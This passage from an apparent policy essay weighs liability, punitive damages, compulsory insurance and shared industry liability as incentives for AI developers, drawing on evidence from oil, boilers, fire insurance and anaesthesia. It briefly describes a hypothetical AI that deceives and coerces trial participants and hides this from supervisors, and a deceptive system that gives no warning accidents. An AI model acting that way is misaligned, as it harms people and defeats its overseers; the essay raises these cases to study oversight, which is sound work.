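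The November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before the sale, shows existing shareholders offering only about 3% of the shares, so nearly all of the money raised should go to the company.

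Anthropic could therefore pay a $20 billion judgment in cash. It could probably also pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which caused $125 billion in damage according to *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025). But Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. If the company failed, secured lenders would be paid first, and victims would usually have to share what was left with its suppliers.

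Raising the company's valuation to $1.5 trillion does not solve Ball's problem either, because a 1% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $15 billion, less than the $20 billion precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth more than $2 trillion, or $4 trillion if, as Baker assumes, a crisis would destroy half its value. Some of the largest technology companies might exceed $2 trillion, but few developers would exceed $4 trillion.

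Trout once thought this was the industry's main problem but came to doubt it. The theory assumes that a company cares only about the money it has now, and not about future profits or anything else its leaders value. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects against those of its shareholders.

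His argument is convincing for a loss of $20 billion. It is weaker for a loss of several trillion dollars, because even the richest developers would leave most of the damages unpaid. Leaders may still want to avoid such a disaster for their own reasons, but that pressure comes from S in the inequality, not from liability.

### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Weil proposes charging developers for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, he would have courts add punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the larger risk.

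In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each participant another $20 million.

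A general formula shows how large such awards would have to be. Let P be the chance of an uninsurable disaster, H its cost, and q the chance of a smaller accident that exposes the same fault. The developer faces the full expected cost of the disaster if the punitive award D satisfies q × D = P × H, or

D = P × H / q

Weil's $2 billion is the right amount only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance of happening, the award would have to be $20 billion.

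A 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion is an expected harm of $1 billion. If the chance of a smaller accident that reveals the risk is 1 in 100, the award for each such accident must be $100 billion to match that expected harm. A proven method that cut the chance of disaster by nine-tenths would then save the developer $900 million in expected awards, so the developer would adopt it if it cost less than that.

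But $100 billion is five times Trout's estimate of the most that insurers could cover. If a developer can pay only $20 billion, its expected payment is $200 million instead of $1 billion, and it will reject a method that costs $300 million. Punitive damages meant to solve the judgment-proof problem can therefore run into the same problem. The award would fit within $20 billion only if the smaller accidents had at least a 5% chance of happening.

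The maximum insurable amount is uncertain. Weil told AXRP that policies seem to stop at about $10 billion, though his original paper had assumed $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let a company raise it by showing that it could buy more coverage. Ordinary damages would cover harm below the limit, and punitive damages would account for the risk of harm above it.

### Would the punitive scheme work?

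Someone would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never occurred. Weil accepts that this is hard but says that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, if only implicitly. He argues that a jury would have an advantage over a regulator because it would know how the system had failed and could hear experts from both sides. He also says that errors by individual juries are acceptable as long as they are not biased in one direction, since developers respond to the awards they expect.

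That last reply holds only while developers can pay. Suppose that half of all juries award $20 billion and the other half award $180 billion, so that the average award is $100 billion, the correct amount. A developer with only $100 billion can pay the smaller award in full but not the larger one, so it pays $60 billion on average. The juries' errors no longer cancel out, and the shortfall grows as experts disagree more widely.

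Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. In the earlier example, a developer that halved its rate of small accidents would halve its expected punishment, from $1 billion to $500 million, but the risk of a catastrophe would stay the same. The court could double the award to $200 billion, but even fewer developers could pay that.

Weil acknowledges the problem. He would make an award larger when preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, and smaller when it would not. In the clinical trial, fixing the deception would have reduced both dangers. Under this rule, a developer would gain little by suppressing accidents unrelated to alignment. It could still hide accidents related to alignment, which would save it more money than hiding any others.

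A deceptive system would pose a more serious difficulty because it might cause no small accidents to serve as warnings. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if such accidents are rare, though he sees no strong reason to expect that. Laboratory tests may expose a dangerous system, but nobody can sue over a test that caused no harm. For this kind of failure, a regulator or insurer that can see test results has an advantage over a court, which can act only after someone has been harmed.

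After a catastrophe, there may be no working court and no company left to sue. Punitive damages for earlier accidents are meant to deal with this, but they work only if those accidents lead to judgments, or at least a credible fear of them, before the most dangerous systems appear. Because lawsuits take years, Weil wants legislatures to set the rules in advance. He also admits that liability does little to restrain developers in other countries unless governments agree to enforce each other's judgments.

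American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. State courts and legislatures could drop that requirement, as Weil proposes, but they cannot remove the constitutional limits that the US Supreme Court has set. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be acceptable. The $2 billion clinical trial award is 200 times the loss. At nine times the loss, it would be $90 million, less than 5% of the risk it was meant to reflect.

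Weil points out that some precedents allow punitive damages many times larger than the actual loss. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Nearly everyone a catastrophe might have killed would be outside the case, so punitive damages on the scale Weil needs would probably fail under current doctrine, even if a statute authorized them.

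Trout has suggested that a government instead charge developers a premium for the disasters that only the state can insure. The premium would act as a tax on catastrophic risk and could pay for safety work. Officials could charge it without a victim and would not have to set it as a ratio to a victim's loss, but they would have to estimate the risk without a failure to learn from.

### Compulsory insurance

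Insurance can create moral hazard, in which a company takes fewer precautions because someone else will pay for the loss. Insurers therefore set deductibles, inspect their customers, refuse bad risks and charge careful companies less. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, insurers have two reasons to help customers become safer. Lower risks let them sell cheaper policies, which attract more buyers, and once they have sold a policy, they keep whatever they save on claims.

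Insurance can make a judgment-proof company more careful. Suppose a start-up has $1 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of harm. Without insurance, it expects to lose at most $10 million a year, so it rejects an alignment method that costs $50 million. With full cover, it must pay a yearly premium of at least $200 million. If the method cuts the risk to 0.1%, the premium can fall to about $20 million, so the start-up saves $180 million by spending $50 million on the method.

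The start-up won't buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of the cover protects other people from losses the start-up could never pay. The law therefore has to require it. The insurer must also be able to tell whether the start-up uses the method. If every developer pays the same premium, insurance raises the cost of doing business without giving developers a reason to adopt the method.

Weil supports an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough money instead. This would bring in a more cautious decision-maker and make the developer pay from the day of release. Early payment matters because, as Trout observes, managers often stay only a few years and tend to neglect disasters that may happen after they leave.

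A government could instead require developers to hold more assets of their own. Trout reports that economists disagree about whether this is better than insurance. Asset requirements may work better when a company mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the amount of damage. On that reasoning, asset requirements would suit an alignment method that prevents failures, and insurance would suit measures that contain them.

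Neither does much to prevent the largest disasters. In Ball's example, an extra $20 billion of cover against a 1% risk costs about $200 million a year, which will not persuade a company to spend $20 billion on prevention. Trout therefore expects compulsory insurance to help with small developers that could not pay for the harm they cause, but to make little difference to large ones. He still favours it for large developers, because he thinks insurers take rare disasters more seriously than young companies do. European rules, for instance, require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years, though even that would not force an insurer to prepare for a 1 in 10,000 disaster.

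Trout wants developers to be required to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents. Ideally, a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its customers, would cover the few leading developers. With no competitors, it would not be pushed to set prices too low, and it would keep the full benefit of any safety research it paid for. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by that developer alone, because the risk would stay with the company.

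Such an insurer would still have to set a price. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains that insurers need a stable record of past losses, which AI does not have, and that one catastrophe could exceed any single insurer's capital. It proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Safer developers would pay less interest, so the bonds could reward a proven method as lower insurance premiums would.

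CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the federal government cover losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required nuclear operators to buy insurance and limited their liability beyond it. Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the state can bear the remaining risk without encouraging carelessness, but that nobody can yet write comparable safety rules for the most capable AI.

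A proven method would partly answer that objection, since the government could require developers to use it as a condition of support. But if the method later failed on stronger systems, taxpayers would bear the risk and developers would have less reason to find the failure early.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman, writing as a law student, proposed that if one AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the rest of the industry would cover the shortfall. American states already use a similar arrangement to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

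Under ordinary liability, a developer that discovers an alignment method loses a commercial advantage if it shares the method with rivals. Suppose instead that the discoverer must pay a quarter of any damages its rivals leave unpaid, and that each year there is a 1% chance they leave $1 trillion unpaid. The discoverer would expect to pay an average of $2.5 billion a year. If sharing the method cuts the risk to 0.1%, it saves $2.25 billion a year, which may be more than the secret is worth. Friedman expects developers to share alignment tools for this reason, and to agree on common safety practices and outside audits. He would exempt these agreements from competition law if necessary.

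Moral hazard is an obvious worry, because a reckless developer could leave others to pay part of its bill. Friedman's main safeguard is to make the developer that caused the harm spend its own money first. It then loses as much as it would today, and its competitors cover losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Those competitors can see technical faults that a regulator would miss, and sharing the losses gives them a reason to object. Friedman would consider exceptions if a failing developer was close to a major safety advance, or if a less careful company might buy its assets. Each exception would weaken the safeguard, though the developer could be made to repay its competitors over time.

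The formula for dividing the bill uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how large a developer is but not whether its systems are aligned. Two developers of equal size would owe the same share even if only one had adopted the method. To reward the careful developer directly, the formula would have to include an audited measure of adoption.

The industry's combined wealth is also limited. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, and a bill of that size could bankrupt the careful developers along with the careless one. The arrangement also doesn't make it easier for a victim to win the original case. Friedman acknowledges that developers will not fear a share of their rivals' liability if courts rarely find those rivals liable.

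## Statistical studies of liability and compulsory insurance

In theory, liability makes companies careful as long as they can pay. Economists have tested this on companies that ship oil, build aircraft and make vaccines. A company facing heavier liability can take more care, give up the dangerous activity, or move it into another company with few assets. Only taking more care would spread an alignment method. The danger might still shrink if the weakest developers gave up, but moving the work into such a company would leave the danger in place and deprive victims of their chance of compensation.

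### Harm to customers

The evidence that liability improves safety is weakest for product liability, meaning a manufacturer's liability to its own customers. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviewed studies of whether products became safer as American lawsuits multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s. It found no measurable improvement in any of the three industries that researchers had examined closely.

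Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on product liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before courts made the manufacturers strictly liable. John Graham compared car makers' liability with road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found that liability had essentially no effect on deaths. He also examined five dangers in cars, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, which could explode in a collision. Manufacturers made improvements mostly because they feared for their reputations and were under pressure from regulators. Liability wasn't necessary for the improvement in any of the five cases, though it may have brought the change sooner in some, partly because lawsuits attract publicity.

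The third industry made the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Lawsuits against its manufacturers rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, but the vaccine stayed the same. This is weak evidence about adoption because the manufacturers had no proven alternative to switch to. American regulators did not license a gentler version until 1991.

These studies test whether liability makes companies take more care, but they could have missed a modest benefit because regulation, technology and driving habits were all changing at the same time. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the literature is small. They also point out that buyers and regulators watch aircraft, cars and vaccines unusually closely, which leaves less room for liability to improve safety. They think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such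 as fishermen after an oil spill.

Their review also includes a study in which Randy Nelson and James Drews found that strict liability had increased small-aircraft accidents, because it depressed sales of new planes and pilots kept flying older, more dangerous ones. Greater liability for AI developers could similarly increase harm if it raised the price of new, aligned models and customers stayed with old ones.

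### Research and new products

Liability might also work by making companies look for safer designs. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' expected liability costs with their research spending and new products. The average level of liability in the sample raised research intensity by 15%. If intensity means research spending as a share of sales, a company that would otherwise have spent 4% of its sales on research spent about 4.6%. The extra effort went more into products than into manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning what they sold.

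At very high levels of liability, the effect on innovation turned negative. Companies may therefore put more work into their products when liability is moderate and hold products back when it is severe. But the study measures research and product launches, not injuries, and some of the research may have had nothing to do with safety. Companies with many novel products may also attract more lawsuits, which makes cause and effect harder to separate.

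The first half of the result matters less once somebody has proved a method. The second half applies to the punitive awards Weil proposes, which are probably far larger than anything in Viscusi and Moore's data. Such awards might delay a model's release instead of making the model safer, though Weil would sometimes welcome the delay.

### Moving the danger to another company

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards whose harm takes years to appear, such as workplace exposure to a substance that later causes disease. The delay lets a large company hand the hazardous work to a small one, which may have no money or no longer exist when the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression to relate the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980 to the hazards of each sector. They linked a surge of small corporations in risky sectors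 to the change in American liability rules in the early 1970s.

*Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) quotes an estimate that liability increased the number of small corporations in the whole American economy by roughly 20%. That is a very large effect, and the method can't fully support it. A regression on new firms shows where small companies appeared, but not whether large companies moved dangerous tasks to them. Other changes in the 1970s may also have favoured small firms in the same sectors.

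Brooks tested the same prediction on oil tankers and found the opposite. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised shipowners' liability and let states impose unlimited liability, as most coastal states did. Shipping companies warned that responsible carriers would leave American waters to owners of rusting ships with nothing to lose. Brooks used Army Corps of Engineers records to measure the share of crude oil shipped between American ports that the 20 or so largest oil companies carried themselves. That share rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and was about 67% from 1992 onwards. These companies also began to carry significantly more petrol and distillate fuel oil, which the Act also covered.

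Brooks explains this with an example. An oil company can spend 2 on care and face a 2% chance of an accident, or spend 10 and face a 1% chance. An accident does 1,000 of damage, and a successful voyage is worth 100. If the company ships the oil itself, it earns an average of 79 with the careful option and 76 with the careless one, so it takes care. A contractor with only 500 to lose would choose the careless option, because it would pay for only half the damage. The two companies would then earn an average of 86 together, so contracting out is more profitable, but victims would bear the other half of the damage from any accident.

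Now suppose that, with probability *q*, a court makes the oil company pay whatever the contractor can't. The joint profit falls to 86 − 10*q*, so the oil company does better to ship the oil itself once *q* exceeds 70%. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the threshold drops to about 57%. Heavier liability thus discourages outsourcing, as long as courts are reasonably likely to make the company that hired the contractor pay.

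The tanker data are less conclusive than they look. President Bush signed the Act in August 1990. Even if the large companies had carried every barrel from then on, their share for the year would have been only about 55%, so at least part of the jump happened before the Act became law. The companies may have acted in anticipation, or the records may have changed. The figures also leave out imports, 70% of which were carried by independent foreign tankers, according to Jin and Kite-Powell (1999).

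A more serious weakness is that Brooks counted subsidiaries as part of their parent companies. Many oil companies responded to the Act by moving their ships into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names, such as Exxon's Sea-River. So the study shows that the largest companies didn't hand their oil to unrelated shippers with few assets, but the parent companies may still have shifted the risk to their subsidiaries.

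*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2017) tested how shielding parent companies from liability for their subsidiaries affects safety. In 1998 the US Supreme Court, in the *Bestfoods* case, made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some courts had already applied this rule, so plants in their districts served as the comparison. The sample covers 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each. Where the ruling gave parents new protection, their plants released about 5–9% more toxic waste onto the ground, apparently because the companies invested less in reducing pollution. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Akey and Appel add that the increase came mainly from plants whose parents were close to financial distress.

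This study provides the cleanest evidence in the group that liability affects care, because the law changed for some plants and not for others. The effect is modest, though, and the study measures routine pollution rather than accidents. The lesson for AI is that a developer short of cash has the most to gain from putting a risky product into a separate company.

### Compulsory bonds for Texas oil wells

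The best test of compulsory insurance comes from Texas. When an oil or gas well runs dry, its operator must plug it to protect groundwater. Small operators could avoid the expense by going bankrupt, leaving an "orphan" well for the state to plug. A 2001 law required every operator to hold a bond, which in effect guaranteed that somebody else would pay if the operator didn't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of a bond depended on the operator's finances and safety record.

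Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's records to measure what happened. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The regulator, not the operator, chose the renewal month, so Boomhower could compare similar firms with and without bonds at the same moment. In Boomhower's figures for firms that were already producing before 1997, the smallest left the industry in large numbers while the largest hardly reacted:

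| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as bonds became compulsory | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Output from the smaller 80% of firms fell by about 5% as they became bonded. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Departing firms orphaned about 3 wells a month, down from about 16. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25% per lease. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

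The study therefore shows weak firms leaving and risky work moving to companies with more to lose, the reverse of what Ringleb and Wiggins described. It is less clear how much more care the surviving firms took. Violations would have fallen even if no firm had improved, because the worst operators left. The effect on blowouts, the largest in the study, is the hardest to explain because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual operators.

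The bonds were also small. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*, an operator with 100 or more wells had to post $250,000, while plugging a single well cost $20,000 to $40,000. The bond would therefore pay to plug only 6 to 12 of the operator's wells. Texas is not unusual. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 states. By April 2026 Texas had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). The backlog might have been larger without the bonds, but they didn't prevent it.

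Newer work suggests that companies still transfer their liabilities to weaker companies. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states and found that low-earning wells were especially likely to change owners, often going to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, an idle well was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that had stayed with its owner, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). A small firm with low costs may be able to keep an old well producing, which could explain some sales, but this explains less about sales of wells that had already stopped producing.

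### What carries over to AI developers

Plugging an oil or gas well is about as proven as a safety method can be, and its price is known. Yet the United States has an estimated 2.1 million unplugged abandoned wells. Evidently, proof alone doesn't lead companies to adopt a method when they can avoid paying for it. AI developers would have a stronger incentive in one respect. An operator has to plug a well when it no longer earns anything, whereas a developer would pay for alignment while its model was earning money, and so would have a business to protect.

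The Texas results support Trout's expectation that compulsory insurance would mostly affect small developers. A bond scaled to ordinary accidents would push some start-ups out of the market and make others prove that they were careful, but it would hardly affect the richest developers, as was the case with the large drillers.

The evidence on outsourcing matters more for large developers, because they often sell access to a model to smaller companies, which build agents on it and deal with the public. If victims can sue only the company that ran the agent, a developer can leave the riskiest uses to smaller companies with few assets, as Ringleb and Wiggins would predict. If courts can also hold the developer liable, Brooks's model predicts that it will supervise those uses closely or keep them in-house. A legislature that wanted liability to spread an alignment method would need to decide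 who pays for harm that the smaller company can't cover.

None of these studies can show how a developer would respond to the threat of a catastrophe. They count frequent events, such as plane crashes, toxic releases and orphaned wells, across hundreds or thousands of companies. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so researchers would have no comparable group exempt from a new law. They would also have no cases to count if the disaster had never happened.

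The size of the harm is a further obstacle, because no study in this literature observes a harm larger than an entire industry could pay for. Exxon survived the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which cost it about $2 billion for restoring the environment and more than $300 million in private settlements. Texas could make a small driller careful because a richer insurer backed it and could estimate the cost of a bad well. No private insurer could do that for a developer whose model might do trillions of dollars of damage. *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes*, written after the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster of 2010, proposes an annual tax on the expected harm that a company could not pay for, much like the government premium that Trout suggested for AI. The Texas evidence supports charging in advance, but only for losses small and frequent enough to price.

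## How insurers made safety practices standard in earlier industries

The Texas bonds reduced harm mostly by driving weak companies out of business. Elsewhere, insurers have told their customers which precautions to take. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) sorts insurers' methods into seven kinds: pricing by risk, turning customers away, writing conditions into the policy, managing claims, advising on prevention, paying for research and working with regulators. Insurers helped to establish a safety practice in most of the cases that optimists about AI insurance cite as proof that this works (boilers, fire and cars), but a law or a professional body made the practice universal.

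### Steam boilers

In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to HSB, the insurer founded as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Many factory owners expected their boilers to explode eventually and kill a worker or two. In 1865 the boilers of the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* exploded, and more than 1,800 people died.

A group of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, had been debating the problem for several years, and the company opened in June 1866. It sold inspection and insurance together. Insurance gave the owner a reason to let an inspector in and the company a reason to inspect properly, since the company would pay if its inspector missed a crack.

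HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023) reproduces an 1871 report on the company's inspections. In January of that year, inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, including 25 fractures and 14 burned plates. Owners could repair such faults, and an inspector could check the repair on the next visit. The company (HSB) says its "Hartford Standards" soon became the usual specifications for designing, building and maintaining boilers.

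Yet boilers kept exploding. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* quotes the company's records for 1880, which list 170 explosions that killed 259 people and injured 555. That is nearly twice as many explosions a year as in the 1850s. The country had far more boilers by 1880, so the risk from each one may have fallen, but the totals aren't enough to tell. They also don't separate insured boilers from uninsured ones, and comparing the two would be the best way to see what inspection achieved.

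In March 1905, almost 39 years after the company opened, a boiler explosion destroyed the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 150. Massachusetts then adopted boiler rules, including a pressure limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron systems. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a fuller Boiler Code in 1914. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes opposition from some manufacturers, who objected to limits on pressure, and from several railway managers, who wanted different inspection rules. ASME could not enforce the code, so it depended on states and cities to adopt it, and many had their own rules. In 1919 Ohio's chief inspector met his counterparts from other places to start making the rules consistent.

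The insurer had shown that regular inspection was practical and had worked out much of what a safe boiler required. But owners could decline the insurance, and only legislation reached those who did. Better steel and the spread of electric motors also made factories safer, so insurers deserve only part of the credit for the later fall in explosions. The delay is worrying for AI, because owners had been able to buy knowledge of how to find a dangerous boiler for about 40 years before the law began to require its use.

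### Fire

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all have ties to a company that insures AI, write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Benjamin Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer buildings. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that the city's insurers encouraged building in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. But Franklin had also helped found a volunteer fire brigade in 1736, before he turned to insurance, so it is hard to tell how much the brigade and insurance each contributed to the improvement.

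The later history of fire insurance is a better guide. By the late nineteenth century, American fire insurers set prices using rating schedules. An inspector started from a basic rate, added charges for hazards such as a wooden roof, and subtracted credits for protection such as sprinklers. Owners could see what each improvement would save them. If sprinklers cut the rate on a $100,000 mill from 2% to 0.5%, the owner would save $1,500 a year, so a $6,000 system would pay for itself in four years.

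Electricity created a hazard that local inspectors were poorly equipped to judge. In 1894 the engineer William Merrill, with money from insurers, opened the testing laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories. One laboratory could test a product for every insurer. In 1896 insurers helped found the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), largely to replace conflicting rules for installing sprinklers. In 1905 the insurers' trade association published a model building code, which cities could adopt as law.

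Fire insurers had two advantages in making safety practices standard. First, they often agreed their rates together, so an owner who disliked an inspector's charges could not easily find a cheaper insurer. Second, their interests were wider than any single owner's. Trout explains that a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, which benefits an insurer that covers most of the street but not the house's owner. An insurer can therefore have a financial reason to reduce harm to third parties.

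Insurers wrote many of the fire-safety rules, but the fall in large city fires had several causes. A model code had no effect until a city enforced it. Cities also built water mains and paid for professional fire brigades, and builders turned to steel and concrete.

### Anaesthesia

The closest match to a proven alignment method comes from American hospitals in the 1980s, where a few experts wrote a set of precautions for anaesthesia and the whole profession adopted them within a few years. Eichhorn (2020), who chaired the committee that wrote them, describes this in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*. Anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts. Lawsuits had multiplied since the mid-1970s, and the title of a 1982 television documentary included the warning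 that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage.

The hospitals' insurer, CRICO, started the effort. Jeffrey Cooper, who also served on the committee, recalls in a letter published as PSQH's *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership* that CRICO's head of loss prevention asked the chiefs of anaesthesia to deal with the causes of the claims. CRICO gave Eichhorn access to its closed claims, whereas insurers usually responded to rising costs by fighting lawsuits and lobbying for limits on payouts. The committee concluded that the most important common fault was failing to watch the patient closely enough. For example, nobody would notice that a breathing tube had gone into the oesophagus, or that a ventilator hose had come loose, until the patient had been harmed.

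Harvard adopted its standards in March 1985. They mostly required what careful anaesthetists already did, such as staying in the room and checking blood pressure regularly. The committee kept the demands modest because it expected older colleagues to resist. It even left out the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood, although the argument over this almost split the committee. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that this resistance never came. *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring?*, from the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), describes guidelines that Arizona's anaesthetists had issued a month before Harvard's.

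The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted a national version of the local rule in October 1986, less than two years after the rule was introduced. It required a continuous heart trace, an oxygen analyser and an alarm for disconnected ventilators, and it encouraged pulse oximetry. In 1989, once the sensors were widely available, the ASA made pulse oximetry compulsory too. Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, found that virtually all American anaesthetists followed the standards although no national regulation required it.

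Low cost helps to explain the speed, since a hospital paid for the monitors once and spent very little on each patient after that. The law mattered too. The Harvard and ASA committees deliberately called their rules "standards" and not "guidelines", and Eichhorn says a doctor who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient was certain to lose in court. The profession had already decided what reasonable care required, whereas the judge in *The T.J. Hooper* had to decide for himself that a tug should carry a radio.

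Insurance premiums fell later. Insurers charged anaesthetists a multiple of what the lowest-risk doctors paid. Pierce (1989) reports in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* that this multiple had fallen from 5.0 to 3.5 at two large insurers and to 3.0 at CRICO. If the basic premium stayed the same, a fall from 5.0 to 3.0 would cut an anaesthetist's premium by 40%. Eichhorn found that premiums for anaesthesia faculty fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991. The average anaesthetist's premium in 1985 was $18,112, according to Medical Economics.

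Most of these cuts followed a fall in claims, so they can't explain why anaesthetists adopted the standards, but some later discounts rewarded adoption directly. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports that by the end of 1990 some insurers were agreeing to charge less to anaesthetists who followed the ASA standards. In New Jersey, where official standards took effect in August 1989, one insurer cut anaesthetists' premiums by an extra 9% because claims had fallen. *Insurance Premiums Cut in New Jersey* (Moss) adds that the insurer expected the new standards to reduce claims further. CRICO later charged 35% less to anaesthetists who trained on simulated emergencies, an incentive the doctors had asked for.

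It is much less clear how many lives the standards saved. Eichhorn examined about a million operations on fairly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals from 1976 to 1988 and found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia. Only one happened after the standards came in. But the standards covered only the last three years, about a quarter of the period, so one would expect only two or three accidents in that time even if nothing had changed. Islam and Auerbach note that the difference was not statistically significant.

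Eichhorn cites a later review showing a more than fivefold fall, and he treats the lower premiums as a form of proof because actuaries would not reduce them without evidence of lower risk. But premiums fall when claims fall for any reason, including better drugs and training. The timing also suggests that other causes contributed. APSF's *Good News and Bad News on Safety* (1987) refers to several years of anecdotal evidence that accidents were declining, and to supporting data from an insurer in December 1986, only two months after the ASA vote. Islam and Auerbach cite estimates of about 5,000 American deaths a year from general anaesthesia in the 1970s and roughly half that in the 1980s.

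A randomised trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients found no difference in deaths or complications, although the sensors detected more episodes of low oxygen. A review cited in *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* found that oximetry reduced such episodes by 33–67% but had no significant effect on deaths. None of the trials was large enough to show whether oximetry reduces deaths. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, there would be about two such deaths in a trial of 20,802 patients, too few to compare the groups.

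Some claims about the improvement go well beyond this evidence. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that anaesthetic deaths had fallen from 2 in 10,000 operations to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) checked this claim against mortality studies from 1966 to 2000 and criticised the reference cited for it.

Anaesthetists adopted the standards before anyone had proved that they saved lives, because the precautions were cheap and sensible and ignoring them was legally risky. A proven alignment method would have far better evidence behind it, but it might not be cheap. Watching a patient more closely adds little to the cost of an operation, whereas a method that makes a model slower or weaker loses its developer sales.

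### Cars, factories and nuclear plants

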